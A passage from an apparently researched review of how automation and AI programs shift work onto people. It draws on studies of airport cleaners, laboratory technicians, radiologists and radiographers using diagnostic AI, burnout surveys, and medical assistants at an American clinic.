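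| Watching and restarting robots, cleaning up after them | Airport cleaners | Added to their existing rounds |
| The same for laboratory robots | Biofoundry staff | A recognized part of their job |
| Checking, matching and standardizing data | Scientists, often junior, and technical staff | Largely invisible in measures of output |
| Writing down solutions for others | Copier technicians, factory operators | Xerox gave credit but, in Canada, no time |

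In most of these cases, the work went to people with little say over the decision to automate. The airport's administrators chose to run the robots by day, and cleaners dealt with the consequences. Biofoundries are an exception, because they employ people to keep the machines running and charge customers for that work. The work there may be no easier, but managers know it exists and can hire for it. The airport cleaners asked for one person to be in charge of the robots, which would have had the same effect.

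Technicians also benefited from automation. The synthetic biologists no longer had to make hundreds of identical transfers by hand, and users of biofoundries moved from hundreds of data points to thousands or tens of thousands, which let them study questions they couldn't study before. Several took pride in the automated procedure, which they regarded as their own creation. Skilled mechanics became more valuable to their garages because they knew when to disregard the software. Barley's CT technologists gained a larger role in decisions.

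These gains mostly went to people who could control the automation or learn how it worked. Airport cleaners could do neither. Four of them asked for an app to send a robot to a spill, which would have made the robot a tool they could use on their rounds. Scientists in Hou's interviews similarly wanted assistants that would monitor an experiment, organize the laboratory's knowledge or do chores while they did the skilled work themselves. Automation usually leaves monitoring to people, but it was the first task these scientists would have handed over.

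### Tasks, effort and mental load

These studies show that automation added tasks, but not that it added mental load. A scientist who spends three hours programming a robot instead of pipetting has a more complicated job, but may find it less tiring. Someone who likes variety may rate five short tasks as easier than one long one. The most direct description of mental load in these studies comes from the airport cleaners, who said in workshop conversations that they had to keep track of the robots.

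The load questionnaires in the hospital studies, however, could easily miss this kind of work. People who rate a task just after finishing it leave out preparing the rack beforehand and writing a tip that evening. As in the trials of note-drafting tools, their ratings also leave out any load that has moved to a colleague, such as matching the numbers on the samples.

The researchers' choices of what to study may also make the added work look larger. Kang and Fox set out to record cleaners' experiences that managers' and engineers' accounts had left out, and Ribeiro and colleagues focused on routine tasks. Such studies are good at finding hidden work, but they give poor estimates of how it compares with the work that disappeared. Among these cases, only the French Eureka trial compared similar groups with and without a new system, and that system contained the technicians' own knowledge.

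### Does the extra work fade?

The extra work, like the strain of supervising AI agents, may ease with experience and better equipment, in which case these researchers watched an awkward early period. Meckin's study of a five-year centre gives some support for this. In the fourth year, the technical staff persuaded the computer scientists to automate the matching of sample numbers. Meckin also expected plate measurements to go unnoticed again once they were in the robots' programs, since each type of plate needs measuring only once.

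Other work comes back with every run. Someone has to tap each new rack of tips and check each new set of data. This work shrinks only if engineers remove the cause, for instance with a robot that can straighten a crooked tip. The biofoundry staff Tian and Sterman interviewed in 2026, seven years after Meckin's paper, were still watching over robots, though in different laboratories.

Airport cleaners were still reporting daily stoppages two years into the trial, which is a long time for early problems to last. But the trial never had a stable period in which to become easier, because the manufacturer was testing early software in the terminal and the airport kept changing its signs and readmitting passengers. Roosevelt Forward's *Patchwork Nation* (2025) argues more generally that designers present patchwork as temporary while technology's problems persist. Its examples include the contractors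 who removed violent images from social media a decade ago and those who now remove them from AI training data. The problem outlasted the original system, and the work moved to other people in another country.

How long the extra work lasts depends on how often the equipment, its surroundings or the demand for output changes. Xerox's copiers had been in offices for years when Orr studied their repair, yet technicians kept meeting new faults, some of them caused by improvements. The improved circuit board stopped burning out, but because of it two experienced technicians spent four hours searching for a fault that the manual had made harder to find.

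## How work is divided in imaging departments that use AI

Imaging departments usually decide who will do what before an AI program arrives. The radiographer, whom American hospitals call a technologist, takes the image, the program marks or sorts it, and the radiologist decides what it shows. The law can reinforce this plan. In Denmark, only radiologists may interpret and report chest X-rays, as Zając, Andersen and colleagues note in *Towards Clinically Useful AI* (2025).

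Several research teams have since watched or interviewed staff in imaging departments that use AI, mostly between 2019 and 2024, when each AI program did one narrow task. Like Barley, they recorded who did the work and who made the decisions, but did not measure mental load.

### Three departments in one American hospital

Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, compared three departments of a teaching hospital. Over ten months from January 2019, they spent more than 500 hours watching radiologists make over 1,000 diagnoses and held 33 interviews. Each department had its own AI program. All three used neural networks, had performed well in published tests and gave no reasons for their results. Following regulators' guidance, the radiologists formed their own judgement before looking at the program's result. The two differed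 in most cases, and the radiologists became less certain.

| | Lung cancer | Breast cancer | Bone age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images available for checking | Many thin CT slices, earlier scans | Eight views of the breasts, earlier images | One X-ray of the hand |
| Radiologists' main doubt | Whether they had found every nodule | Whether a spot was malignant | Little, until they saw the program's result |
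| What the program showed | Circles around possible nodules | Marks on spots it classed as malignant | An age in years and months |
| What radiologists did when it disagreed | Investigated, and regularly changed their minds | Looked briefly and mostly dismissed it | Looked again and rarely changed their minds |

The chest radiologists had a good way to check the program's results. A nodule, a small lump that may be cancer, looks much like a blood vessel on a single CT slice, but radiologists can tell them apart by scrolling through the neighbouring slices, because a vessel continues and a nodule ends abruptly. When the program circled a spot that they had not noticed, the radiologists scrolled, changed the contrast and looked at older scans. One of them found three unexpected circles, rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis. Lebovitz and colleagues call such checks "AI interrogation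 practices". The checks took extra time, but the radiologists were more certain of their diagnosis afterwards, even when they rejected the program's result. One afternoon, when the results failed to load, a radiologist messaged and telephoned the technician, started another case while she waited, and only reluctantly wrote her report without the results.

The breast radiologists each evaluated more than 100 patients a day and spent less than three minutes on each. An extra minute of checking per patient would have added over an hour and a half to the day. They looked briefly at the program's marks and dismissed most of them as false alarms, such as scars or harmless calcium deposits. One complained that the program marked some deposits and ignored others that looked identical. Deciding whether a spot was malignant was even harder than finding it, and the marks did not help with that decision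 because they came without reasons.

Radiologists estimate bone age, a measure of how far a child's skeleton has matured, by comparing an X-ray of the hand with a book of standard images, one for each year. The AI program gave ages such as 11 years 8 months, a precision that the radiologists could neither reproduce nor explain. It roughly agreed with them in about a third of cases. In the others, they went back to the same X-ray and book, saw nothing new and usually kept their first answer. Published studies had reported that the program agreed with radiologists on whether a bone age was normal or abnormal in over 95 per cent of cases. The findings are compatible because two readers can differ by a year and still agree that a child is within the normal range.

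All three departments were positive about adopting AI, so resistance to it doesn't explain these differences. Lebovitz and colleagues suggest three other factors: whether the program reduces doubt, how much time radiologists have, and how much other evidence they can use to check a result. Other evidence matters because a result that comes without reasons may still be easy to check if the answer is visible in the image. But the departments differed in several ways at once, so comparing them can't show which factor mattered most.

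Of the three groups, the chest radiologists took on the most verification work and valued their program most. Radiologists may still welcome a program that adds work if that work resolves a doubt they already had.

Lebovitz and colleagues argue that when radiologists don't engage with a program, the arrangement is close to automation, although a person is formally in charge. This would be true of radiologists who accepted results without thinking, but those at Urbanside mostly ignored the results, so they did the original task unaided, with an extra step at the end. Whether patients suffered is unclear, because the hospital lacked full information on their later health. In one case, a breast radiologist called a woman back about a spot the program had not marked. A colleague looked at the new images and judged the spot harmless, which was consistent with the program's result.

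The radiologists also had no direct way to teach their programs, so they could monitor and intervene but not carry out the teaching stage of Sheridan's cycle. American regulators did not allow an approved program to keep learning in use, so a radiologist could dismiss the same kind of false mark every day and the program would not change until the manufacturer released an update.

### Radiographers with a diagnosis to deliver

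The programs at Urbanside affected the radiologists' work, but a program can also change the work of the person who takes the image. Galsgaard and Buch found this in Denmark, as they report in *Sorting Out Agencies in AI-supported Radiological Work Practices*. In 2022 and 2023, they shadowed staff at two hospitals in 20 sessions of two to three hours and held 24 interviews with 14 people.

At the first hospital, radiographers sent knee X-rays to a program that graded osteoarthritis (wearing of the joint) within 25 seconds. The radiographer then told the patient the result. Patients without osteoarthritis had an MRI scan within two hours. Before the hospital used the program, patients often waited a long time for someone to read their X-rays.

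On the first day, a radiographer whom the researchers call Alfa was about to give a patient the program's diagnosis of osteoarthritis. Beta, a more senior radiographer who helped to manage the project, had looked at the images in the next room and disagreed. A radiologist agreed with Beta that the patient probably did not have osteoarthritis, and Beta sent the patient for an MRI scan despite the program's result.

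The project team then discussed what to do about future errors. Having a person confirm every result would use up the time the program was supposed to save. Training radiographers to check the results seemed contradictory, because managers were also asking them to trust the program. The team decided to keep the original procedure and not to draw attention to the error. Radiologists would review the images two to three weeks later, but by then any patient given a wrong result would already have gone home with it.

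The radiographers started checking anyway. Alfa took "an extra look" at each X-ray, read the program's written justification and consulted a senior colleague when there was strong disagreement. Alfa found it interesting to learn more about reading knees, but this made each examination longer. The extra work is patchwork in the sense described earlier, because the hospital had introduced the program as able to read images as well as a senior radiologist.

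Beta said that radiographers "definitely make the decision" about what to do but do not assess the images. This distinction is hard to maintain with patients, and Alfa did not know whether to present the diagnosis as coming from the radiographers, the radiologists or the program. The program also marked signs unrelated to arthritis, and nobody had told the radiographers how to respond. Barley's CT technologists gained influence by learning to interpret images, whereas the Danish radiographers had to explain the program's interpretation.

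Beta later regretted stopping the procedure and thought it would have been better to see how the program performed the next time. Although nobody had forbidden Beta to overrule the program, Beta had doubts because the project aimed to save the health service money and the interruption seemed to put that at risk.

Most radiographers have little training for this role. In a 2023 survey of 322 British radiographers and students, 70.8 per cent reported no formal education in AI, and many worried that relying on it would erode their skills (Walsh, Stogiannos and colleagues, 2025, *R-AI-diographers*). Because more than half had never knowingly used AI, the survey is better evidence of what radiographers expect than of how AI affects them.

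### A second reader who is no longer independent

The second Danish hospital used a program to replace part of the usual independent double reading in breast screening. The program was the first reader for cases it rated low-risk, and a radiologist was the second. Two radiologists still read the cases it rated medium or high risk.

The new plan kept two readers but changed what the second one knew. The screen showed the first reader's name. If it was the program, the radiologist knew that the case was low-risk, and if it was a colleague, the risk was higher. One radiologist, whom Galsgaard and Buch call Theta, had begun "zooming in on NT-AI's markings" to look for errors, instead of reading the whole image with an open mind. (NT-AI is the researchers' term for AI that does one narrow task.)

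Independent readers are valuable because they make different mistakes. Suppose, with invented figures, that each reader misses one cancer in five. If they read independently, both miss 4 per cent of cancers (0.2 × 0.2). If the second reader follows the first in half of the cases and reads the rest independently, both miss 12 per cent (0.2 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2)). This matters most in the low-risk group, because the program has underrated any cancer there.

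Knowing the program's opinion doesn't necessarily make screening worse. In the MASAI trial, radiologists saw the risk score by design, and detection rose. The Danish radiologists, however, discovered the influence of the program's opinion on the job and had received no clear instructions about it.

The same program affected the radiologists in different ways. Theta recalled more women when the score was in the middle range, even without seeing anything suspicious, and spent more time on each screening. Eta became slower after two colleagues overlooked a large cancer that the program had marked. They recalled the woman only because they had noticed something else in the same breast. Tau, who had over 30 years' experience, often ignored the program because it slowed the work down. Sigma found it reassuring and considered it much safer than a junior radiologist as a first reader.

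By a year and a half into the project, the head of the department had noticed that the program was handling most cases and that junior radiologists were losing opportunities to practise. The department limited the program to low-risk cases so that trainees could learn on the more complex ones. The original plan had treated first readings only as work to save, although new radiologists also learned by doing them.

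### Who may overrule the program

Radiologists at all these hospitals were formally free to overrule the program. How they used this freedom depended partly on whether they or the program rated an image as more suspicious.

Anichini, Natali and Cabitza (2024), in *Invisible to Machines*, provide a third set of cases, from France in 2019 and 2020. They watched three trainee doctors use a program for chest X-rays for about 20 hours. Pandemic restrictions kept them from observing the users of a mammography program, so they interviewed five of them by video. The three studies can be compared for breast imaging:

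| Place | Evidence | When the program was more suspicious | When the radiologist was more suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urbanside | Observation and interviews | Radiologists mostly dismissed the marks | They kept to their own judgement |
| Danish hospital | Shadowing and interviews | One radiologist recalled more women, another often ignored the program | The radiologist who recalled more women also found low scores easy to overrule |
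| French centres | Interviews only | Radiologists rejected the frequent false marks on scars | Some dropped minor doubts |

The French radiologists were unusual in setting aside a suspicion when the program had marked nothing. One said that she sometimes wanted an extra picture because of a slight asymmetry, but felt she could skip it if there was no mark. She and others considered such hunches subjective and the program more objective. At Urbanside, by contrast, a radiologist said that the absence of a mark could never justify cancelling a biopsy.

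The stakes may explain part of this difference, since an extra picture matters less than a biopsy. The type of evidence may also contribute, because the French radiologists described their own habits and nobody observed how often they dropped a doubt. If they did so regularly, the program reduced their load by settling questions they would otherwise have investigated. Patients benefit only if the program is better than the radiologist at judging slight irregularities, which the interviews cannot show.

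### What the image leaves out

Radiologists often have good reasons to overrule a program because they have information about the patient that it lacks. In the French hospital, the chest program labelled cavities in a patient's lung as tuberculosis, the disease it was originally built to find. The trainee ruled this out because the emergency doctor's notes and the patient's history pointed to pneumonia. The mammography program regularly gave scars from earlier operations a score of 9 or 10 out of 10. Cancer centres often monitor women after surgery, so the program's users saw this error repeatedly.

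Zając and colleagues studied radiologists' needs more broadly, observing 18 radiologists and 4 radiographers for 67 hours at nine medical sites, four in Denmark and five in Kenya. They had expected large differences between the countries, but the type of site mattered more. A specialised Kenyan hospital handled chest X-rays much as a specialised Danish one did. Thirteen of the radiologists had some experience with AI, but only one used it every day.

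Most programs for chest X-rays detect abnormalities, and radiologists had little use for this when the abnormality was obvious. Which abnormalities are obvious depends on the reader. Most participants wanted a program to alert them to a collapsed lung, which can be an emergency, but a specialist who frequently saw collapsed lungs on X-rays taken after operations thought such a program was "not that useful".

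Besides analysing images, the radiologists spent much of their effort on tasks such as deciding which X-ray to read next, often with little information. In one Kenyan hospital, the system labelled every examination as urgent, so the radiologists ignored the label. Receptionists told them which patients were waiting, and radiographers alerted them to emergencies they spotted while taking the images, although radiographers had no authority to report them. This coordination, known as articulation work, made the official procedure function, and a program that only analyses images does not replace it.

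Radiologists also spent time finding and comparing old images. One Danish radiologist called these images "gold", because a spot that has not changed in five years is not cancer. Radiologists also measured by hand whether the heart took up more than half the width of the chest, a sign that it is enlarged. They wanted programs to make these measurements, fetch the old images and show what had changed. The head of a Kenyan department with 500 unreported X-rays wanted a program to send the apparently normal ones to junior radiologists and the rest to senior ones. This division was meant only for emergencies, because juniors who saw only normal X-rays would learn too little.

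Another proposal was a program that compares the radiologist's finished report with the image and sends an alert only if the report is missing something. Radiologists would still judge each image independently, and they wouldn't have an extra result to read in every case. But this would save effort only if the program rarely disagreed with them. Programs like those at Urbanside, which disagreed with radiologists in most cases, would have interrupted them most of the time.

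The radiologists made these suggestions while working, when the researchers asked how AI could help at that moment. The suggestions therefore reflected real difficulties, but nobody has shown that programs built to meet them would help. The project also illustrates why AI programs so often don't meet radiologists' needs. It included a company that planned to sell the finished system, and its partners had fixed the type and amount of data available before the fieldwork began, so the product could not include some of the radiologists' ideas.

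### How radiologists learn what to trust

This kind of learning began long before the current programs. From the late 1990s, Mark Hartswood, Rob Procter, Roger Slack and their colleagues studied how mammograms were read in breast screening. Some of their research was on computer-aided detection, an older kind of software that marks suspicious spots to help radiologists miss fewer cancers. According to Anichini and colleagues, these ethnographies showed that radiologists had to work to learn the software's strengths and weaknesses, and that this knowledge became part of their skill in reading images. The software spread widely in breast imaging, but Zając and colleagues cite evidence that it did not improve patients' outcomes.

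The later studies found the same learning process. Alfa learned when to question the knee program, and Urbanside's chest radiologists learned how to check a circle on a scan. But learning about a program does not always lead people to use it. After years with their program, Urbanside's breast radiologists quickly dismissed its marks because they knew well how it behaved.

S. G. and Lyytinen, in *Distributed Cognition and Human-AI Delegation in Knowledge Work*, report the first findings of a 15-month ethnography in an American radiology department with 250 radiologists. They found that radiologists had to keep adjusting their "epistemic trust", meaning their confidence that a piece of knowledge is reliable and applies to the case at hand. One radiologist described how a program could make an impressive finding and then miss an obvious fracture. Radiologists' difficulties varied largely with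 whether they could check a result against another accessible view of it. This agrees with the evidence from Urbanside, although S. G. and Lyytinen observed for only a little over 50 hours across four specialties, about a tenth as long as Lebovitz and colleagues.

Junior radiologists relied on the programs more than senior ones. Some waited for the program to confirm their reading, and some were criticized for trusting it. Seniors worried that juniors would skip the hard practice of learning to recognize patterns. Some trainees in France shared this worry. Their program displayed its result in green or red beside the image, so they looked away and closed its window until they had finished their own reading.

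Whether radiologists can follow the rule of judging first therefore depends partly on the software. Urbanside's breast radiologists had to click a button to see the marks, but the bone-age program put its answer into the draft report. One of S. G. and Lyytinen's participants said that the AI "flashes at my face" and that this biased the reading from the start.

Staff at a Swedish hospital reported much less trouble. For *Radiology Staff Experiences With Integrating Artificial Intelligence Into Radiology Practice*, Nilsen, Svedberg and colleagues interviewed 12 of the 40 employees of one department in 2023 and 2024. The interviewees trusted their program and cared little that it did not explain its results. One radiologist said, "I do my review in parallel", and added that if the results match, "you gain trust".

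Agreement with a radiologist is a weak test of a program when most images are normal. If 5 scans in 100 show a blood clot, a program that never marked anything would still agree with an accurate radiologist on the other 95. Trust depends on how the program does on the few scans that show disease, and in daily work it can take a long time to see enough of them. According to one radiologist, the hospital's staff also tested the program on between a hundred and a thousand of their own cases before they introduced it.

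The contrast with Urbanside may be smaller than it seems. Some of the Swedish program's most valued findings were blood clots in the lungs, which a radiologist may be able to confirm on the scan, as Urbanside's chest radiologists did with nodules. Nilsen and colleagues also note that everyone they interviewed had volunteered, so people who viewed AI favourably may have been more likely to take part. They did not observe staff at work, so they could not tell whether staff checked the program as carefully as they said.

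### Who answers for an error, and who explains the result

The head of the Danish screening department said that responsibility "is always the doctor's and the doctor's alone". A radiologist at Urbanside gave the same reason for reading every case closely.

The rule is clear when one radiologist accepts or rejects a result, but less clear when several people are involved. Eta wondered who would be responsible if one radiologist disagreed with the program and a second then sided with it, and whether the department would have to keep adding readers until most agreed. Eta assumed that radiologists and programs would one day share responsibility but could not imagine how. Tau feared that the radiologist would become "a machinist" who served the program, keeping the responsibility while the program gained the authority.

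At the knee clinic, people checked images without being officially responsible for the diagnosis. When the team discussed who would answer for the program's errors, a radiologist half-jokingly suggested the department's managers. Radiographers who took an extra look were protecting patients, but they had no formal duty to do so, and the hospital's procedure would still look complete on paper if they stopped.

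Someone also has to explain the findings and choose what to leave out. A French radiologist left tiny, harmless nodules out of a report because mentioning them might alarm the patient's doctor and lead to unnecessary treatment. A Kenyan radiologist who wrote reports for remote clinics without a doctor suggested symptoms for staff to check first, since they might otherwise give a child antibiotics just because the report said "pneumonia". A program that listed every abnormality would make these reports worse, even if each finding was correct.

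AI programs can also help radiologists explain results to patients. One French radiologist reassured a patient by saying that the AI had not found a high probability of cancer either, and felt less alone with an uncertain decision. The program made the conversation easier without changing the diagnosis. This could reduce the emotional burden of the work, but if the program is wrong, both the doctor and the patient will be more confident than they should be.

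### Programs that settled into their planned role

The clearest observed case is the lung program at Urbanside. Radiologists there used it as the hospital intended, consulting it after their own reading for a second opinion that could change the diagnosis. In the Danish screening department, the program remained the first reader for low-risk cases, although this changed how the second reader worked. The knee program also stayed in place, alongside the radiographers' unofficial checks.

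The Swedish program seems to have settled in best, judging by the interviews. Patients could wait for their result instead of going home and coming back. Technologists said they had more contact with radiologists than before. Both changes went beyond reading images and required the department to reorganize its work.

Reaching that point took a lot of effort. One radiologist said it could take a year to get a final answer on whether a hospital could introduce such a program. Staff then had to test it, configure it, train their colleagues and decide who would follow up the patients it flagged. Even in routine use, it quite often froze, lagged or logged people out. Radiologists had promoted the program from the start, and one who acted as a "super user" answered colleagues' questions and passed their requests for changes to the manufacturer. Through these requests, the department could indirectly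 teach the program, an option that Urbanside's breast radiologists seem to have lacked.

More accurate programs would solve some of the problems in these departments. If the programs marked fewer scars by mistake, breast radiologists would have more reason to look closely at the remaining marks. But radiographers would still need guidance on how to explain a diagnosis, and trainees would still need practice at the work the program has taken over. Departments have to decide how to provide both, and the knee clinic's managers faced those decisions only after the program had made its first known mistake.

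## Who gets the time that automation frees?

When a program shortens a task, the working day usually stays the same length, so the freed time can go to rest, more cases, harder cases or new duties, such as checking the program. Suppose, with invented figures, that a radiologist spends two hours a day on simple scans at a load of 30, in arbitrary units, and six hours on other scans at a load of 60. Multiplying hours by load gives a total of 420. A program then handles half of the simple scans, which frees an hour.

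| What fills the freed hour | Load during that hour | Total for the day | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest | 0 | 390 | −7% |
| Checking the program's results | 50 | 440 | +5% |
| More scans of the ordinary kind | 60 | 450 | +7% |
| Unusually difficult scans | 80 | 470 | +12% |

The program took over the easiest work, so any other work that fills the freed hour is more demanding than the work it replaced. The day gets lighter only if the worker spends that hour resting. A researcher who timed only the simple scans would find the same time saving however the hour was used.

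Automation could realistically leave radiologists with harder cases. Parikh and Lexa (2026), in *Radiologist burnout*, argue that radiologists who read only complex scans all day, such as brain scans after tumour surgery, may find the work stressful. Normal scans refresh their memory of healthy anatomy. Many American practices pay by volume with little regard for complexity, so radiologists who lose the quick cases could also lose income.

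Some people get more rest. According to the survey in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), leisure during working hours rose by 1.3 percentage points of working time among people who used generative AI, or about half an hour in a 40-hour week. Employers would not see this benefit in their productivity figures, because the workers finish the same tasks with less effort.

### Extra work that nobody asked for

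Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, found a different result at a 200-person American technology company. Ye spent eight months there, watching people work and attending meetings, and interviewed more than 40 employees. *Harvard Business Review* published the findings in 2026, and Ye explained them in an interview with Counts, a writer at the university's business school.

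The company gave employees broad access to generative AI, and their work intensified in three ways, often without anyone telling them to do more. They took on tasks that a colleague would previously have done, or that nobody would have attempted. They sent prompts to the AI during lunch, before meetings and in the evening, so work filled what used to be pauses. They also did several things at once, for example by running AI in the background while they reviewed code or sat in a meeting.

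While employees were prompting and experimenting, they felt momentum and felt able to do more. Looking back over a longer period, some said they felt busier, more stretched and less able to disconnect. People who fill in a load questionnaire straight after a task might therefore report the momentum but not the strain.

Ye expects the extra effort to become the norm. If employees produce more because they enjoy the new tools, their managers get used to the higher output, and the employees then have to keep it up. Ye also warns that constant switching and less recovery can impair judgement and increase errors.

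This is good evidence of how work can expand, because Ye saw much of it happen and began without a fixed hypothesis. It is weaker evidence of how much work expanded, because Ye relied partly on employees' memories of their work before AI, had no comparison company and did not measure mental load. Staff at a technology company may also be unusually keen to experiment. The survey's extra half-hour of leisure is an average across many workers, so it can be true even if work expanded at this company.

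### Small savings and long queues in radiology

In breast screening, automation would free little time. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* estimates that reading screening mammograms takes up 9 per cent of radiologists' working time at Norway's 16 breast centres. If a program replaced one of the two readers, that share would fall to 4.5 per cent, freeing about an hour and a half in a 35-hour week. The rest of the job, such as examining women with symptoms, would stay the same. The saving may be even smaller, because the researchers assumed one minute per reading and the recorded average was 41 seconds. At that speed, it would be about 3 per cent of working time.

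The saving also depends on how many women the radiologists call back for further tests, since each of these appointments takes about an hour. Replacing one reader would save 3.3 person-years across Norway. If the recall rate rose from 3.2 to 5.5 per cent, the extra appointments would take 4.6 person-years. By the same figures, the saving would disappear at a recall rate of about 4.9 per cent. False alarms hardly increased in the MASAI trial, so the recall rate may not rise this much.

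British radiology departments have little chance to turn time saved by automation into rest. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*, which every department's clinical director completed, reports a 32 per cent shortage of consultant radiologists. Demand for complex scans grew by 9 per cent in a year and the workforce by 4.3 per cent, so demand per radiologist rose by about 4.5 per cent. At that rate, rising demand would cancel a 10 per cent cut in reading time per scan in less than two and a half years. Consultants spend only 48 per cent of their time reporting scans, so such a cut would free less than 5 per cent of their week.

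Three quarters of departments now use AI. The census asked the directors how each use had affected workloads over the previous 12 months:

| Use of AI | Departments using it | Of these, less work | Of these, more work | Less work, as a share of all departments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreting images | 58% | 13% | 15% | 8% |
| Taking images | 41% | 16% | 32% | 7% |
| Deciding which images to read first | 26% | 23% | 8% | 6% |
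| Scheduling staff | 13% | 15% | 25% | 2% |
| Managing referrals and appointments | 12% | 6% | 11% | 1% |
| Drafting reports | 11% | 24% | 0% | 3% |

Report drafting has the best result, and the College recommends more AI for administrative work. But the 24 per cent refers only to departments that use AI for drafting. Going by the census figures, England has fewer than 170 departments, so the best result probably comes from about four of them.

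Taking images has the worst result, even though AI makes scanning faster. The Royal College of Radiologists suggests that faster scanners produce more scans for radiologists to report. Patients then wait less for a scan, but radiologists have a longer queue.

In the Royal College of Radiologists' *AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains, says RCR*, 81 per cent of British cancer centres use AI to plan radiotherapy, and 76 per cent of those report less work. The program outlines the tumour and nearby organs on the scan, and an oncologist checks the outlines. Drawing them by hand can take hours, so AI can save much more time here than in reading a mammogram. These reports come from heads of service, and their staff may have seen less of the benefit.

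### When waiting starts to seem wrong

The anthropologist Van Voorst (2025), in *"No longer morally justifiable" temporal dynamics of care*, studied what happened to the time saved by a program that makes detailed drawings of a patient's organs and cancer. Van Voorst interviewed and observed staff at a Scandinavian hospital whose radiologists had helped to develop the program. It produced a drawing in about 15 minutes, compared with four hours by hand. Patients could get a diagnosis and a treatment appointment on the same day, a process that had sometimes taken two days.

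Nearly all the clinicians had expected to spend the saved time with patients, for example explaining the treatment in more depth or calming their nerves. When van Voorst asked what they had done with it, they often laughed and said that they checked the program for errors or trained it. It made mistakes when a patient was obese or lay on one side. Many also spent several hours a week uploading images to improve it, which they called voluntary because their managers had not asked for it. The clinicians did not see more patients either.

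Their idea of an acceptable wait had changed too. Shortly before, it had been normal for a drawing to take four hours. One radiologist said that once they knew how fast the program was, it was "simply not morally justifiable to wait for a human doctor". Clinicians admitted a few hours would probably make no difference to a patient with advanced cancer, but still felt they should work faster. This pressure came from their own sense of duty, strengthened by talk of a coming crisis in health care, and it would be hard for a manager to remove.

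The radiologists considered drawing by hand essential for learning to spot the program's errors, but most expected trainees to stop practising it because it was too slow. Future supervisors would then have less of the skill that Bainbridge thought they most needed.

The study explains the change in attitudes better than it explains where the saved hours went. The program saved nearly four hours per drawing, so anyone who had made several a week should have had time left over even after checking and training it. Van Voorst did not time the work, and the clinicians were often too busy for the researchers to watch them closely. Some of the time may have gone to tasks that nobody mentioned.

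### Do radiologists who use AI burn out more?

If freed time turns into more work, people who use AI might become more exhausted. Liu, Ding and colleagues surveyed 6,726 Chinese radiologists in 2023 for *Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Burnout* (2024). Among those who regularly used AI to interpret images, 42.9 per cent had burnout, compared with 37.3 per cent of the others. Burnout was defined as a high score on emotional exhaustion or on detachment from other people, and only exhaustion was clearly more common among AI users.

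Busy departments may adopt AI first, and the survey supports this explanation. Of the AI users, 79 per cent worked in the highest tier of hospitals, compared with 44 per cent of the others. AI users also typically worked 45 hours a week and read 131 images a day, compared with 40 hours and 100 images for the others. When the researchers weighted the two groups to make them more alike, burnout was 40.9 per cent among AI users and 38.6 per cent among the others. The gap shrank from 5.6 points to 2.3, so measured differences between the groups account for more than half of it. Even after weighting, AI users worked slightly longer hours and read slightly more images, which could explain some of the remaining gap.

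Workload probably doesn't fully explain the link between AI use and burnout. Among radiologists with a low workload score, those who consistently used AI had 1.73 times the odds of burnout of those who didn't use it regularly (confidence interval 1.20 to 2.49). But exhausted radiologists may turn to AI for help, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. That would also explain why burnout was more common among the heaviest users.

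The weighting could also hide part of the harm. If a hospital buys a program and then gives its radiologists more images to read, the extra images are one way AI exhausts them. Comparing only radiologists with similar workloads removes this effect. The remaining gap of 2.3 points could therefore be larger or smaller than AI's actual effect.

A second Chinese survey found the opposite. According to Parikh and Lexa, Fang and colleagues surveyed radiologists and technologists in 68 public hospitals and found less burnout among radiologists who had used AI for longer. Radiologists may get better at using AI, or those who found it exhausting may have given it up. Both surveys, like the "brain fry" survey, questioned people only once. To find out whether AI use affects burnout or burnout affects AI use, researchers would need a stepped-wedge trial, like the one that tested AI scribes in Wisconsin.

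In Liu's survey, the link between AI and burnout was strongest among radiologists with low acceptance of AI. Liu and colleagues suggest that these radiologists may become less satisfied with their jobs, particularly if they have to use AI.

### How medical assistants kept the extra work under control

The best-documented counterexample comes from an American medical centre that Katherine Kellogg calls River. For *Local Adaptation Without Work Intensification*, Kellogg observed the centre's primary care department for three months before it started using a new feature in its patient records and for 18 months afterwards, until June 2014. The feature applied fixed rules to each record and flagged patients who were due for a vaccine, a diabetes test or a cervical smear. It was much simpler than today's AI, but it raised the same question of who would do the work that came with it.

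The department had 47 doctors and 14 medical assistants. Most assistants had a year's training, and their main job was to take patients to a room, weigh them and measure their blood pressure. Doctors welcomed the software because they expected it to free them for complex cases. They asked the assistants to look up the next day's patients in advance, list the vaccines due and go through the list with the doctor before the clinic opened. This saved the doctors time by using up the assistants' quieter hours. One assistant said that "nothing went away" and "stuff was just added."

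The assistants attended the meetings where doctors planned these changes, but they kept quiet because they feared being seen as troublemakers. Then two of the best assistants began looking for less stressful jobs elsewhere at River. This gave the managers their own reason to act, because they had to keep the department staffed.

They let the assistants spend the first half of each staff meeting alone together, so the assistants could raise a complaint as a group, without anyone's name on it. The assistants said that whenever their doctors had no clinic, managers sent them to cover the department's blood laboratory, so they lost the hours they needed for the new work. They proposed sending patients to the hospital's laboratory downstairs when the department's own was short of staff.

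This worked only if enough doctors took part, and each doctor had an incentive to let colleagues put up with the delays. The managers presented the change as a trial and persuaded the doctors who led the teams to try it. When the managers found that patients had to come upstairs first to collect printed labels, they had the software changed to print the labels downstairs. They also tracked which doctors were cooperating, and the team leaders told their teams how they compared with the others.

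The same process happened twice more, because the doctors kept finding new tasks for the assistants:

| Round | What doctors added | What the department changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Looking up vaccines the day before | Assistants no longer covered the blood laboratory |
| Early 2014 | Double-checking the software, explaining vaccines, doing work that temporary staff couldn't do | Corrected two vaccine rules, trained the assistants, replaced temporary staff with permanent ones |
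| Spring 2014 | Different extra tasks for each doctor | Set one standard list of tasks and judged assistants only on that list |

In the third round, assistants recorded how long they spent preparing for each doctor. Most doctors needed about 10 minutes of preparation, but one needed 50 or more. After the team leader showed these figures at a meeting, that doctor stopped making the extra requests.

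By the end, assistants described a manageable pace and new skills, and some brought their own suggestions to the doctors. Doctors had more time for complex patients, and managers had stopped losing staff. Kellogg attributes this to an alliance between the assistants and the managers, whose aims were both served by a standard list of tasks. The assistants wanted limits on their work, while the managers wanted to keep their staff and make every team work in a similar, efficient way.

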